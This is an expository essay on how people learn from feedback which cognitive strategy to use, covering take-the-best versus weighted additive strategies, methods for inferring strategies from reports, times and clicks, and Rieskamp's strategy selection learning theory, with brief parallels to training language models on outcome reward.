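# Learning which cognitive strategy to use from feedback

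## The problem of choosing how to think

People usually have several ways of solving the same problem. Psychologists who study strategy selection investigate how people come to use one rather than another, and how success, failure and practice affect that choice. Much of the evidence comes from children doing arithmetic and adults making decisions in laboratories. A related question has since come up in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models (systems that produce text) by rewarding correct answers.

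Suppose a five-year-old has to work out 3 + 5. On Monday she puts up three fingers, then five more, and counts all of them from one to eight. On Wednesday she starts from five, the larger number, and counts "six, seven, eight." On Friday she remembers the answer. The following Monday she may well go back to counting on her fingers.

Adults vary too. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) reanalysed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which participants had to pick the more profitable of two company shares. Each share had six yes-or-no cues, which differed in validity, meaning how often a cue points to the better share when it distinguishes the two. One strategy, Take The Best (TTB), is to use the most valid cue that distinguishes the shares and ignore the rest. Another, the weighted additive strategy (WADD), is to add up all the cues, each weighted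 by its validity, and pick the share with the higher total.

Counting on, remembering, TTB and WADD are all strategies. A strategy is a procedure for solving a class of problems that has at least one alternative, and a person's repertoire is the set of strategies she has available for a task. *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications* (Christensen-Szalanski and Beach, 1977) divides a decision strategy into the steps a person takes to compare the options and the rule that turns their results into a choice. This definition is broad enough to include acting on a homily or out of habit.

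When a teacher tells a child "right" or "wrong", the child gets outcome feedback, which is information only on whether, or how well, the final answer succeeded. If the teacher watches her count on her fingers and points out that she counted one twice, that is process feedback, which is information on the quality of the steps that led to the answer. Often only outcome feedback is available. An investor, for example, sees how a share performed, but nobody tells him whether he weighed the evidence well. He has to work out for himself which earlier step or choice deserves credit for the result, a task called credit assignment.

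### Why a strategy is harder to reward than an action

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to higher rewards. This is easiest to picture when the choices are actions. For example, a gambler choosing between two slot machines pulls one lever, sees the payout and knows which machine it came from.

Researchers cannot directly observe which strategy a person uses. A child's answer of "eight" looks the same whether the child counted or remembered. Rieskamp warns that describing people as selecting a strategy is always an interpretation of how well that strategy fits their behaviour. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, take seriously the rival view that people have one process of gathering evidence and only shift the threshold at which they stop. TTB and WADD would then be the two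 ends of a single scale. Their data did not let them decide between the two views. Learners, too, may only partly know which strategy they used. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, lists some awareness of the rule used as one of the things a person needs in order to learn from experience.

Strategies also take time. A teacher marks the answer correct whether a child counts eight fingers or remembers it, but counting takes several seconds longer. A child who attended only to the teacher's marks would have no reason to stop using her fingers. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, therefore value a strategy on a given problem by the expected worth of its answer minus a penalty for the time it takes.

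The worst problem for credit assignment is that rival strategies often agree. Suppose share A has a "yes" on the cues with validities .90 and .80, and share B has a "yes" on the cues with validities .75 and .70. TTB picks A because of the first cue. WADD adds up the validities, giving A 1.70 and B 1.45, so it also picks A. If A does better, an investor who used WADD will think well of it, even though checking one cue would have earned him the same money with much less reading. If A lacked its second "yes", WADD would switch to B, by 1.45 to .90, while TTB would stay with A. The outcome can distinguish the two strategies only on pairs like this, where they make different choices.

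Researchers who model this kind of learning must decide how to treat the ambiguous successes. In strategy selection learning theory, the model that Rieskamp applied to the share experiment, each strategy has an expectancy, an accumulated payoff that determines how often a person chooses it. When two strategies both predict the choice a person made, Rieskamp divides the credit in proportion to the probability the model assigned to each one beforehand. If the repertoire contains only those two, their relative expectancies stay the same, but the total grows, so later evidence changes them less. This rule is a convention for cases where the researcher cannot see which strategy a person used, and it leaves open how people themselves divide the credit.

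Outcome feedback can also mislead the child about which strategy is good. She may count on, which is a good strategy, but skip "seven" and answer nine. The feedback then counts against counting on, although her mistake was in carrying it out. She may also guess the correct answer, eight, and the praise she gets then counts in favor of guessing.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty. A language model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and training with it makes the text that led to correct answers more probable. In the simplest version, every step in that text gets credit, whether or not it helped.

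### Weighing costs and benefits first

The older account of strategy selection gave learning a smaller part. Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people want the strategy that requires the least investment for a satisfactory solution, and that their choice therefore depends on the problem, the surroundings and the person. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach had already worked out the mechanism in their technical report. A decision maker attaches to each strategy in the repertoire a subjective probability *P* that it will lead to the correct decision. A correct decision is worth *U*<sub>C</sub> and an incorrect one *U*<sub>I</sub>. Using the strategy costs time, effort and perhaps money. The expected net gain is then

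*P* · *U*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *P*) · *U*<sub>I</sub> − cost = *U*<sub>I</sub> + *P* · (*U*<sub>C</sub> − *U*<sub>I</sub>) − cost,

and the decision maker should take the strategy for which this is largest. What makes accuracy worth paying for is the gap between *U*<sub>C</sub> and *U*<sub>I</sub>. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach also supposed that cost climbs ever more steeply as strategies become more accurate, so that past some point extra care is a waste.

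They illustrated the role of the gap with two pay plans. Under the first, a worker gets $1,000 for a correct decision and nothing for an incorrect one. Under the second, he gets a $500 salary and another $500 if he is correct. We can add some invented numbers. Going by one cue gives him a .70 chance of being right and costs him effort worth $50, while weighing all the cues gives him a .85 chance and costs $150. On pure commission, the careful strategy has the higher net gain, $700 against $650. With the salary, the quick one does better, $800 against $775, because being right adds only half as much. An employer who wants careful decisions should therefore offer the commission, while the worker should prefer the salary. The same scheme covers tiredness, which makes deciding take more effort and so favours simpler strategies, and deadlines, which rule out slow ones.

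"Effort" in this scheme was still a loose idea. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured it by breaking each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counting the steps. In their computer simulations of ten strategies, some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as full weighing with much less effort, though none did well everywhere. Under time pressure, several shortcuts beat full weighing, presumably because a strategy with fewer steps gets further before time runs out.

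People behaved somewhat as they should have according to the simulation. In one experiment, 16 participants chose among gambles, sometimes with a limit of 15 seconds. Payne and colleagues scored accuracy as the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a participant achieved. Accuracy averaged .62 without time pressure and .48 with it. Under pressure, participants worked faster, concentrated on part of the information and changed their way of choosing. Ten other participants, who had a milder limit of 25 seconds, mostly just sped up. The samples were small, but the experiments show the same people changing their approach from one problem to the next.

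Time pressure reduced accuracy mainly in the first block of problems. By the second block, participants were nearly as accurate under time pressure as without it. This does not fit well with the idea that people weigh everything up beforehand. Payne and colleagues themselves suggested that people may learn with experience which shortcuts are appropriate.

It never became quite clear how deliberate the weighing was supposed to be. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach thought that people consider payoffs and costs in some rough way but don't consciously make all these computations. Sometimes the weighing is plainly deliberate. Payne quotes a participant who, faced with a long list of apartments, announced, "I'm not going to work through all the characteristics."

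### The regress, and how learning avoids it

If a person picks a strategy by weighing costs and benefits, that weighing is itself a strategy, which must also have been chosen somehow. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) makes the more general point that any strategy for choosing among options can also be used to choose among strategies. For instance, someone could eliminate strategies one feature at a time, first the slow ones, then the ones that strain memory. But she would have had to choose that method over the others, and so on without end.

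Lieder and Griffiths point out that a complete cost-benefit analysis would usually take substantially longer than just carrying out the most accurate strategy, so a person who did the analysis to save effort would use more effort than she could save. Rieskamp adds that nobody has said how the mind puts money, accuracy, effort and time on a single scale. Einhorn and Hogarth complained that one can always produce a cost-benefit explanation after the fact, because some set of costs makes whatever a person did look sensible. That complaint seems a little hard on Payne and colleagues, who counted steps in advance and derived predictions from the counts, but it does apply to looser cost-benefit accounts.

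Learning from results stops the regress. The learner keeps some record of how well each strategy has worked and tends to choose the ones with better records, without needing another strategy to make that choice. According to Lieder and Griffiths, researchers abandoned deliberate weighing for simpler models that learn directly from experience because of the regress and the effort the analysis required.

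The share experiment gives some idea of how the two accounts differ. Each cue cost a participant 1 penny to look at, and a correct choice earned 7 pence. Anyone who bought all six cues could make at most 1 penny after paying for them, whereas blind guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. People who weighed costs first should therefore have started with a strategy that uses little information. Rieskamp estimated an average initial preference of .59 for WADD and .41 for TTB, with 14 of the 24 participants leaning toward WADD and 10 toward TTB. Bröder and Newell report that participants in several other stock-market experiments also began by looking up a lot of information. They suspect that people feel safe when they have used all the information and must learn what they can ignore.

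This is decent but not decisive evidence against weighing in advance. Participants got feedback from the first choice, so their initial preference was inferred using Rieskamp's model, not observed directly. A defender of the older account could also say that participants did not know at first which cues were good, and that buying a few was a reasonable way to find out.

The two accounts are compatible. Rieskamp allows that people may form initial preferences by roughly weighing costs and benefits, and that experience then overrides those preferences. Payne had similarly suggested that people learn over time which features of a task go with which costs and benefits, and end up with rules such as "if there are many options, start eliminating". After that, they respond to the feature and no longer weigh the costs and benefits.

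Payne expected learning to be slow and sometimes incorrect, because people often lack the information they need, especially when chance affects the results. Learning also leaves a philosophical question open. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) observes that in daily life people do stop moving to higher-order decisions at some point, and asks what would make it rational to stop there. A learning mechanism explains how the mind can stop, but whether stopping there is rational depends on how well the learned preferences serve the person, which experiments can partly test.

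### Four changes that look alike

A child who gets faster at sums over a school year seems to have learned better strategies. This could mean any of four different changes, and we can't distinguish them from the child's average time.

Suppose that small sums take her 5 seconds when she counts all and 4 when she counts on, and that large sums take her 15 and 6. She meets equal numbers of both and uses each strategy half the time, without regard to the sum. Her average is 7.5 seconds. These numbers are made up, but they show the difficulty:

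| What changes | What the child now does | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the better strategy more often | Counts on for 80% of sums, small and large alike | 6.0 s |
| She matches strategies to problems | Still uses each half the time, but saves counting on for the large sums | 5.5 s |
| She executes her strategies better | Chooses as before, but counts a fifth faster | 6.0 s |
| She acquires a new strategy | Remembers a quarter of the answers, in 1 second each, and otherwise carries on as before | 5.9 s |

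A teacher who looked only at the average would see similar progress in every row. The investor's progress could also take different forms. He may start to rely on TTB more often, or learn which pairs of shares call for it. He may learn more accurately which cue is the most valid, and so apply the same strategy with fewer mistakes. Or he may discover a strategy he had never used before.

The four changes depend on experience in different ways. To choose a strategy more often, a learner needs only a record of how well it has worked on average. To match strategies to problems, she must also notice some feature of the problem that predicts which strategy will work. Execution can improve through practice alone, even if her choice of strategy doesn't change. Reward can't give her a new strategy, because it only strengthens what she has already tried. A child who has never counted on can't be rewarded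 for it until she has been taught it, discovered it by accident or invented it herself.

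## How researchers infer which strategy a person used

To learn why a child has become faster at sums, researchers have to find out how she solved each one. They can ask her, time her, tell her which strategy to use, watch what information she looks up, or infer her strategy from her answers. None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone.

### Asking people how they did it

The obvious way to find out which strategy a person used is to ask them. Many psychologists dismissed the answers as introspection, and in *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out to explain when we should believe them. They argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to at the time. A child who thinks aloud while she counts only puts into words what is already on her mind, so talking shouldn't change how she solves the sum. But if the experimenter asks about something she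 never attended to, such as why she counted, she has to infer the answer and may get it wrong.

It also matters when the experimenter asks. Right after a sum, the child may still remember her steps. If she is asked "How did you do these?" after sixty sums, she has to give a general description based on the few she can recall. Practice makes this worse, because steps she has repeated many times become automatic and leave little to report. This is a problem for studying learning, and one reason to be careful with adults who say, after long practice at adding numbers to letters, that they now just remember the answers.

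The wording of the question can bias the answer too. Ericsson and Simon imagine an experimenter who asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, because someone could say it without remembering how she solved the problem. If she immediately describes a particular subgoal that fits the rest of what she did, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembered it. Asking "Did you count, or did you just know it?" is risky for the same reason, because a child who thinks that clever children just know the answer may say that she just knew it.

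Some reports are plainly false. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler describes children who said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. He could detect this because he had videotaped them, but a child who counts silently gives no such clue. (Researchers have a similar worry about whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer.) Ericsson and Simon themselves advise treating a report as behaviour to be explained, with no special authority, and checking it against other evidence.

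### Timing people, and the trouble with averages

Solution times offer such a check. A child who counts on from the larger number makes as many counts as the smaller number, so 3 + 6 takes three counts and 9 + 1 takes one. Researchers call this the min strategy, short for "minimum". If she always uses it, her times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* took this approach early on, using the times of first graders who had practised the procedure for two days. According to Siegler, psychologists then accepted the min model for about fifteen years because it fitted the times of groups and of individual children in Europe and North America.

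In a study published in 1987, Siegler timed children's additions and asked how they did each one. The children described five strategies in all, and most used at least three. They reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Yet the times averaged over all the trials formed the familiar straight line, which on its own would have led him to conclude that the children consistently used the min strategy.

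He then sorted the trials by the strategy the children reported. Where they reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in past studies. Where they reported any other strategy, it always accounted for less than 40%. This strongly supports the reports, because made-up answers would be very unlikely to match a pattern in the children's own solution times.

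Average times can fit a strategy that children use only about a third of the time. Suppose a child counts on from the larger number for half of her sums, taking 1 second to start and 1 second per count, and remembers the answers to the other half in 1 second each. Her average time is 2 seconds when the smaller number is 2, rising to 3 seconds when it is 4 and 4 seconds when it is 6. These invented averages lie on a straight line, so a researcher who saw only the line would wrongly conclude that she always counts on and takes half a second per count.

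Response times can also help identify a person's strategy without averaging across strategies or asking how they got the answer. Thevenot and colleagues had younger and older adults either add two numbers or compare them, then timed how quickly they recognised the original numbers. Calculating is thought to interfere with memory for those numbers, so recognition should be slower after a sum that a person had to work out. If recognition is equally fast after adding and comparing, the person probably retrieved the answer from memory. However, this method can't show which calculation a person used.

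### Making people use a particular strategy

A researcher who knew the strategy used on every trial could still misjudge how good each strategy is, because people use different strategies on different problems. Siegler found that young children count on more often for 9 + 1 and count from one more often for 5 + 5. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for sums like 9 + 1 a child takes 2 seconds to count on and 8 to count from one. For sums like 5 + 5, she takes 8 seconds to count on, because starting from an arbitrary number is hard for her, and 7 to count from one. If she always picks the faster strategy, the researcher sees counting on take 2 seconds and counting from one take 7, a difference of 5 seconds. If she used each strategy on an equal mix of both kinds of sum, counting on would average 5 seconds and counting from one 7.5, so half of the apparent advantage comes from her choosing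 the faster strategy for each sum.

When people choose strategies freely, they may save each one for the problems that suit it, which biases estimates of how well it performs. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, used the choice/no-choice method to avoid this bias. People first solve a set of problems however they like, then solve comparable sets on which the experimenter prescribes a single strategy. The prescribed sets show how fast and accurate each person is with each strategy, so the experimenter can check whether she chose the one that works best for her in the free set. This matters for the study of learning because a child may sensibly choose a "bad" strategy if she is still slow at the good one.

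The method assumes that people use the strategy they are told to use. A child told to count may remember the answer and count anyway for show, and she can't follow an instruction to remember an answer she doesn't know. The experimenter must also know the strategies in advance, and usually allows only a couple of them. On problems where the child chooses freely, the experimenter still has to infer her choice from reports or times.

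### Watching what people look up

In decision experiments, researchers can make part of the thinking visible. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard technique, Mouselab, which hides every piece of information until the participant clicks on it and records what she opens and in what order. When choosing between two shares, someone who uses TTB should open the most valid cue for both, stop if the values differ and otherwise go on to the next cue, while someone who uses WADD should open everything.

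A click shows that a person looked at a piece of information, but she may have ignored it. An anxious investor might open all six cues but use only the best one to decide, and her clicks would look like those of someone using WADD. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that having to click may also change how people decide. A person who would glance over a whole page of figures may become selective when each one takes a click, and more so when each click costs money.

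People also search in ways that fit no textbook strategy. Mistry and Trueblood (2015), in *Reconstructing the Bayesian Adaptive Toolbox*, had 34 students choose among three stocks with four cues each. Each value they opened reduced that trial's reward by 5%, and on average they opened 31% of the values, fewer than four out of twelve. On about 90% of trials, they opened too few to carry out any of the usual strategies, so a researcher who accepted only complete searches would have to discard those trials. Even TTB requires three values, the best cue for each stock.

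Mistry and Trueblood loosened the definitions so that a strategy applies to whichever values a person opened. This lets researchers keep the data, but it makes some strategies harder to tell apart. If someone opens only one cue, adding up the cues and going by the best cue lead to the same choice, so the researcher can distinguish them only by how the person searched.

### Working backward from choices

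Researchers often have only a person's choices to work from. They list candidate strategies, work out what each would choose on every item, and find which one makes the observed choices most probable. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, point out that this works only if the list includes all the relevant strategies and the items lead those strategies to different choices.

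Suppose that people make a mistake in carrying out their strategy 10% of the time, and that a participant chooses as TTB would on eight of ten items where TTB and WADD make opposite choices. She made two mistakes if she was using TTB and eight if she was using WADD. If she was guessing, each choice had a probability of one half.

| Candidate | Probability of these ten choices | How many times likelier TTB makes them |
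|---|---|---|
| TTB | 0.9<sup>8</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0043 | 1 |
| WADD | 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.0000000081 | 9<sup>6</sup>, about 531,000 |
| Guessing | 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.00098 | about 4.4 |

The evidence for TTB looks overwhelming when WADD is the only alternative but modest once guessing is included, so the choices rule out WADD without doing much to establish TTB. A strategy the researcher never considered would beat TTB by a factor of 81 if it predicted all ten choices. The ratio of TTB to WADD also depends on the assumed error rate, and falls to about 4,100 when that rate is 20%.

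The strategy researchers infer depends on which candidates they compare. In *Deterministic response strategies in a trial-and-error learning task*, Mohr, Zwosta and colleagues (2018) asked 85 people to learn by trial and error which of four keys went with each of four symbols. The usual candidate is a reinforcement model, in which each success or failure strengthens or weakens the link between one symbol and one key. A much more sophisticated candidate keeps track of every arrangement still possible. Mohr and colleagues added a simpler strategy, which is to try the keys in a fixed order, such as left to right, and skip any key that already belongs to another symbol. This strategy best explained the responses of 50.6% of the participants during initial learning, and without it the researchers would have had to assign those people to a different strategy. Almost all the other participants also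 seemed to make at least some use of the fact that each key belonged to only one symbol.

Latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, can find strategies that nobody has listed. The researcher must then work out what each group was doing, which can be hard. *Detecting Strategies in Developmental Psychology* proposes a Bayesian method meant to combine the strengths of latent class analysis and of matching children to known rules, and tries it on simulations and on the decisions of 210 children and adolescents.

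The choice of items causes as much trouble as the list of strategies. Jekel and colleagues cite the priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles. In the study that introduced it, the rule made the same prediction as an established theory on 89% of the tasks. When later researchers used more tasks on which the two disagreed, the rule did much worse. Some strategies agree on every item, so choices alone can't show which one a person used. For example, a person who adds up four cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 will always choose as TTB does, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1.

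Decision times can also help, since adding up four cues should take longer than checking one. Jekel and colleagues simulated data from known strategies and tested how often they could identify the strategy behind them. They succeeded most often when they chose items on which the strategies differed most, and they did better still when they used decision times and confidence as well as choices. But items chosen this way may be unlike the decisions people normally face. If a strategy works badly on them, people will stop using it, and the researcher will underestimate how common it is elsewhere.

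### Following a change from trial to trial

Most simple classification methods assume that a person sticks to one strategy, which is a bad assumption when studying learning. Suppose a participant uses WADD for the first five of our ten items and TTB for the last five, and never makes a mistake. Her choices fit each strategy half the time. With a 10% error rate, they would be about 165 times likelier under guessing than under either strategy, so the method would wrongly classify her as guessing.

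To avoid this, a researcher can update her estimate after every trial. Rieskamp's rule for ambiguous successes, which divides the credit according to how probable each strategy was beforehand, ignores what the person looked at. Mistry and Trueblood use the search as well. Suppose the model gives WADD a probability of .60 and TTB .40 before a trial. The participant opens only the best cue, and her choice fits both strategies. If people who use TTB search this way half the time, and people who use WADD do so one time in ten, Bayes' rule raises the probability of TTB to

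(.40 × .50) / (.40 × .50 + .60 × .10) ≈ .77.

TTB then gets 77% of the credit for the reward, whereas Rieskamp's rule would give it 40%. The weakness of this method is that the researcher needs a source for the two search probabilities, which I made up here. Mistry and Trueblood derived theirs from a scoring scheme that they describe as only an illustration.

Jain and colleagues went further with a method they call a computational microscope. They study planning with a game in which the player moves a spider through a web of hidden gains and losses. The player makes three moves along one of six routes and gains or loses up to $48 at each location. Before moving, she can pay $1 per click to see what a location holds. The largest gains and losses are at the ends of the routes, so the best strategy is to look there first and stop after finding the highest possible gain. Beginners often look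 only one step ahead or don't look at all.

The microscope uses a hidden Markov model, in which the player's strategy is a hidden state that produces her clicks. The strategy on each trial depends only on the strategy on the trial before, and the clicks depend only on the current strategy. Each strategy assigns a probability to every possible click, so the model allows for slips. Between trials, the player either keeps her strategy, with probability *p*<sub>stay</sub>, or switches to one of the other 78, each with probability (1 − *p*<sub>stay</sub>)/78. The microscope then finds the sequence of strategies that best explains the whole session.

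The program considers neighbouring trials together, so it doesn't treat every odd click as a new strategy. A simpler version might have two strategies and a *p*<sub>stay</sub> of .90. If a player clearly looks at the ends first on trials 4 and 6, the probability that she kept to that strategy throughout is .90 × .90 = .81 before considering her clicks on trial 5. The probability that she switched on trial 5 and switched back on trial 6 is .10 × .10 = .01. Her clicks on trial 5 would therefore have to be more than 81 times as likely under the other strategy for the program to infer a switch. This filters out slips, but it can also miss a strategy that the player really did try for just one trial.

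Jain and colleagues found their 79 strategies by going through people's clicks by hand and adding a strategy whenever none on the list could explain what they saw. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) proposes having a computer do this. In simulated sessions, the microscope identified the correct strategy on 80% of trials and the correct family of strategies on 92%. That is impressive with 79 candidates to tell apart, but the simulated players used only strategies from the list, so the test can't show that real people use no others.

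When the program analysed real players, 86% of their learning paths were unique. I would not read too much into this figure, because 79 strategies allow a huge number of possible paths. Also, if the program gets one trial in five wrong, two people who learned in the same way can easily appear to have taken different paths. Some paths did recur when strategies were grouped into families. For instance, 6% of players without feedback went from looking one step ahead to searching around places they had already explored, and then to looking at the ends first.

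The experiment also compared three kinds of feedback among 164 participants. One group got no comments but could still see what they earned. Another group learned after each move whether a better one had been available, and had to wait longer after worse moves. The last group got process feedback, which showed after every click how useful that click was and which click the best strategy would have made. Participants used the best strategy on 58% of trials with process feedback, 31% with no comments and 24% with feedback on their moves.

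Process feedback clearly helped, but it nearly gave away the solution, so we can't credit all of the gain to better information about one's own thinking. The finding that feedback on moves did harm is less certain. The size of the reported test statistic suggests that the analysis treated every trial as independent evidence, which thirty trials by the same player are not. Still, telling people that they had moved badly does not seem to have helped them find a better way to plan.

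### One process or several?

All of these methods assume that people have separate strategies to identify. Bröder and Newell considered a rival view, in which people always use the same process and change only their threshold, meaning how much evidence they need before they choose. On this view, an investor might open cues from the most valid to the least, keep a running total for each share, and stop when one share is far enough ahead. If she needs only a tiny lead, she stops at the first cue that distinguishes the shares, as TTB would. If no lead is ever enough, she opens every cue and picks the share with the higher total, as WADD would. When feedback teaches her to need less evidence, a researcher whose candidate strategies include TTB and WADD will report that she switched strategies, although only her threshold changed.

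If she has separate strategies, a success with TTB strengthens TTB, but she learns nothing from it about stopping after two or three cues. If she has one adjustable threshold, the success should make her a little less thorough in general, including in ways that fit neither strategy.

Researchers can look for these in-between cases. If the investor stops once one share leads by .80, a cue with a validity of .90 is enough for her, but she will keep looking after a cue with a validity of .60. A person who uses TTB stops after either one. Researchers can also show the remaining cues for free once the best cue has determined TTB's choice. If the remaining cues contradict the best one, a person who is adding up evidence should become less confident or take longer, while a TTB user's confidence and response time should not change. This test is somewhat biased against TTB, because it is hard not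 to read something that is in front of you.

A third test is whether people mostly move between similar strategies, as they should if learning slowly adjusts a threshold. In the planning game, Jain and colleagues found no significant relationship between how similar two strategies were and how often people moved from one to the other. A model with abrupt jumps also fitted better than one with gradual changes. I think these results count against a slowly moving threshold, at least in planning. They don't rule out a threshold that jumps, and the program could only choose from a list of separate strategies.

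It is hard to tell whether a person is choosing from a list of 79 strategies or using a threshold that may change on every trial, because each model can fit many of the decisions that the other would produce. Jekel and colleagues warn against preferring a model just because it is flexible enough to fit the data. A fairer test would fit both models to some of a person's decisions and compare how well they predict the rest.

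## Reinforcing the strategy that pays best on average

In their strategy selection learning (SSL) theory, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) assume that people have separate strategies and propose that people learn to choose between them by each strategy's expectancy, the reward they expect from it, much as a gambler learns to choose between slot machines. The theory describes context-free selection, in which a person learns which strategy works best on average across all the problems she has met, regardless of the kind she now faces.

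### From payoffs to choices

An investor who starts a new task has usually done something similar before, so in SSL his strategies have expectancies before he makes his first choice. Rieskamp writes the starting expectancy of strategy *i* as

*q*<sub>1</sub>(*i*) = *r*<sub>correct</sub> · *w* · *β*<sub>i</sub>,

where *r*<sub>correct</sub> is the payoff for a correct decision and *β*<sub>i</sub> is the investor's initial preference for the strategy. The preferences lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The association parameter *w* determines how much they count against new experience. If *w* is large, it takes many payoffs to change his mind.

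In the share experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, a correct choice earned 7 pence, and Rieskamp estimated an average *w* of 18. TTB and WADD therefore start with a combined stock of 7 × 18 = 126. Suppose an investor strongly prefers WADD, so that the stock is divided 15 to 3. WADD starts at 105 and TTB at 21, so at 7 pence per success TTB needs (105 − 21)/7 = 12 successes to equal WADD. It needs more if WADD earns anything in the meantime or if the investor pays for cues. If he spends 2 pence on cues each time, a success adds only 5 pence, and TTB needs 17 successes.

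The participants' preferences were much milder than this. With the average split of .59 to .41, WADD starts at about 74 and TTB at about 52, and four successes would put TTB ahead.

On trial *t*, the investor chooses each strategy in proportion to its expectancy:

*p*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) = *q*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *q*<sub>t</sub>(*j*).

With expectancies of 105 and 21, he uses WADD five times out of six on average and TTB once. He therefore keeps trying a strategy he thinks little of, which gives him a chance to find out that it is better. After each trial, he adds the payoff *r* to the strategy he used:

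*q*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) = *q*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*) + *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*) · *r*<sub>t−1</sub>(*i*).

The indicator *I* is 1 for the strategy the person used and 0 for the others, except when several strategies predict the choice the person made and the researcher must divide the credit among them. Losses reduce an expectancy, but SSL keeps it from falling below a tiny positive number.

People also make slips. With probability *ε*, the application error, the investor fails to choose what his strategy recommends. If there are *k* options, the probability that he chooses option *a* is

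*p*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>(*i*) · [(1 − *ε*) · *p*(*a* | *i*) + *ε*/(*k* − 1) · *p*(not *a* | *i*)].

Suppose an investor choosing between shares A and B uses take-the-best (TTB) with probability .60 and the weighted additive strategy (WADD) with probability .40. TTB favours A, WADD favours B, and 5% of the time he mistakenly picks the share his strategy doesn't favour. He then chooses A with probability .60 × .95 + .40 × .05 = .59.

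A strategy earns money only when the investor uses it, so its expectancy depends on how often he has used it as well as on how good it is. Suppose his expectancies are 105 for WADD and 21 for TTB, so he chooses WADD with probability 5/6 and TTB with probability 1/6. If WADD earns an average of 1 penny per trial after paying for all its cues and TTB earns 5 pence, the expected gain on the next trial is 5/6 × 1 ≈ .83 for WADD and 1/6 × 5 ≈ .83 for TTB. The gap between the two expectancies therefore doesn't shrink, even though TTB earns five times as much per use. But TTB's expectancy grows by 4% and WADD's by only 0.8%, and because choice depends on proportions, TTB will eventually become the more likely choice. The shift is slow, since this trial raises TTB's probability only from about .167 to .171.

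### Environments that favour one strategy

To test SSL, researchers can set up a task in which one strategy performs better and see whether people come to use it. TTB does well in a noncompensatory environment, where the weaker cues together can't outweigh the best one, while WADD does better in a compensatory environment, where they can.

In four experiments, Rieskamp and Otto found that feedback substantially improved people's inferences, as expected. In each experiment, the strategy that performed best also best predicted people's choices after enough practice. According to Rieskamp, SSL assigned an average probability of .74 to .79 to the choices people made. The average was .75 in an experiment with three options, where guessing would give .33. The estimated rate of slips was low, at 5% to 7%.

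Rieskamp and Otto also compared SSL with three extended versions of itself and with an exemplar model, in which people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. SSL predicted people's inferences most accurately. The comparison with the exemplar model matters more, because that model explains how feedback can improve people's decisions without their choosing between strategies.

In Newell and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 180 pairs of shares. The researchers looked mainly at the last third, after most of the learning was over, and concluded that 11 of the 24 participants probably used TTB, 9 weighed the evidence in some way and 4 chose at random. Rieskamp reanalysed all 180 trials. He found that WADD predicted people's choices better than TTB at the beginning, despite the cost of the cues, but that TTB predicted them better by the end. SSL fitted this change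 fairly well, assigning an average probability of .71 to the choices people made, compared with .50 for guessing.

Some of this apparent change of strategy may have been participants learning which cue was best. A person can't use TTB properly without knowing this, and the experimenters didn't tell participants how valid the cues were. They only showed them the cues' rank order, after 60 trials and again after 120. The shift toward TTB was strongest after the first of these hints. Some participants may have wanted to rely on the best cue all along but picked the wrong one. Rieskamp calculated what each strategy would choose from the true validities, so he would have counted these people as making mistakes or using WADD. He estimated an application error of .18, much higher than in the 2006 experiments, and attributes it to this problem. SSL also predicted faster learning at the beginning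 than the participants showed. It doesn't model how people learn which cues are good, which participants had to do here while also learning which strategy to use.

### When the environment reverses

In an experiment that Bröder and Schiffer published in 2006, the best strategy could change halfway through. Participants chose among three shares, each described by four cues. Every cue value they looked up reduced their gain by 4%, so looking up all twelve reduced it by 48%. For the first 80 choices, the environment favoured either TTB or a compensatory strategy. For the next 80, half the participants stayed in the same environment and half moved to the other one. Half of those who moved got a hint that something had changed.

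Rieskamp reanalysed the choices using one version of TTB and one of WADD. In the first half, he classified 79% of participants as using TTB where TTB paid, and 58% as using WADD where WADD paid. In the second half, the results depended heavily on what people had learned before:

| First 80 choices favoured | Next 80 choices favoured | Participants who used the better strategy in the second half |
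|---|---|---|
| TTB | TTB | 77% |
| WADD | WADD | 70% |
| WADD | TTB | 65% |
| TTB | WADD | 27% |

Participants who had learned TTB mostly kept using it after it stopped being the better choice. Those who moved to an environment that favored TTB did much better, and almost as many of them used it as participants who had been in that environment from the start.

Participants' starting preferences may explain this difference. Rieskamp estimated an initial preference of .61 for TTB, perhaps because the search costs were obvious. People in the environment that favoured TTB therefore already preferred the right strategy, and 80 choices strengthened that preference. Those in the environment that favoured WADD first had to overcome their preference for TTB. WADD had only recently begun to predict more of their choices when the environment reversed, so they had less to unlearn.

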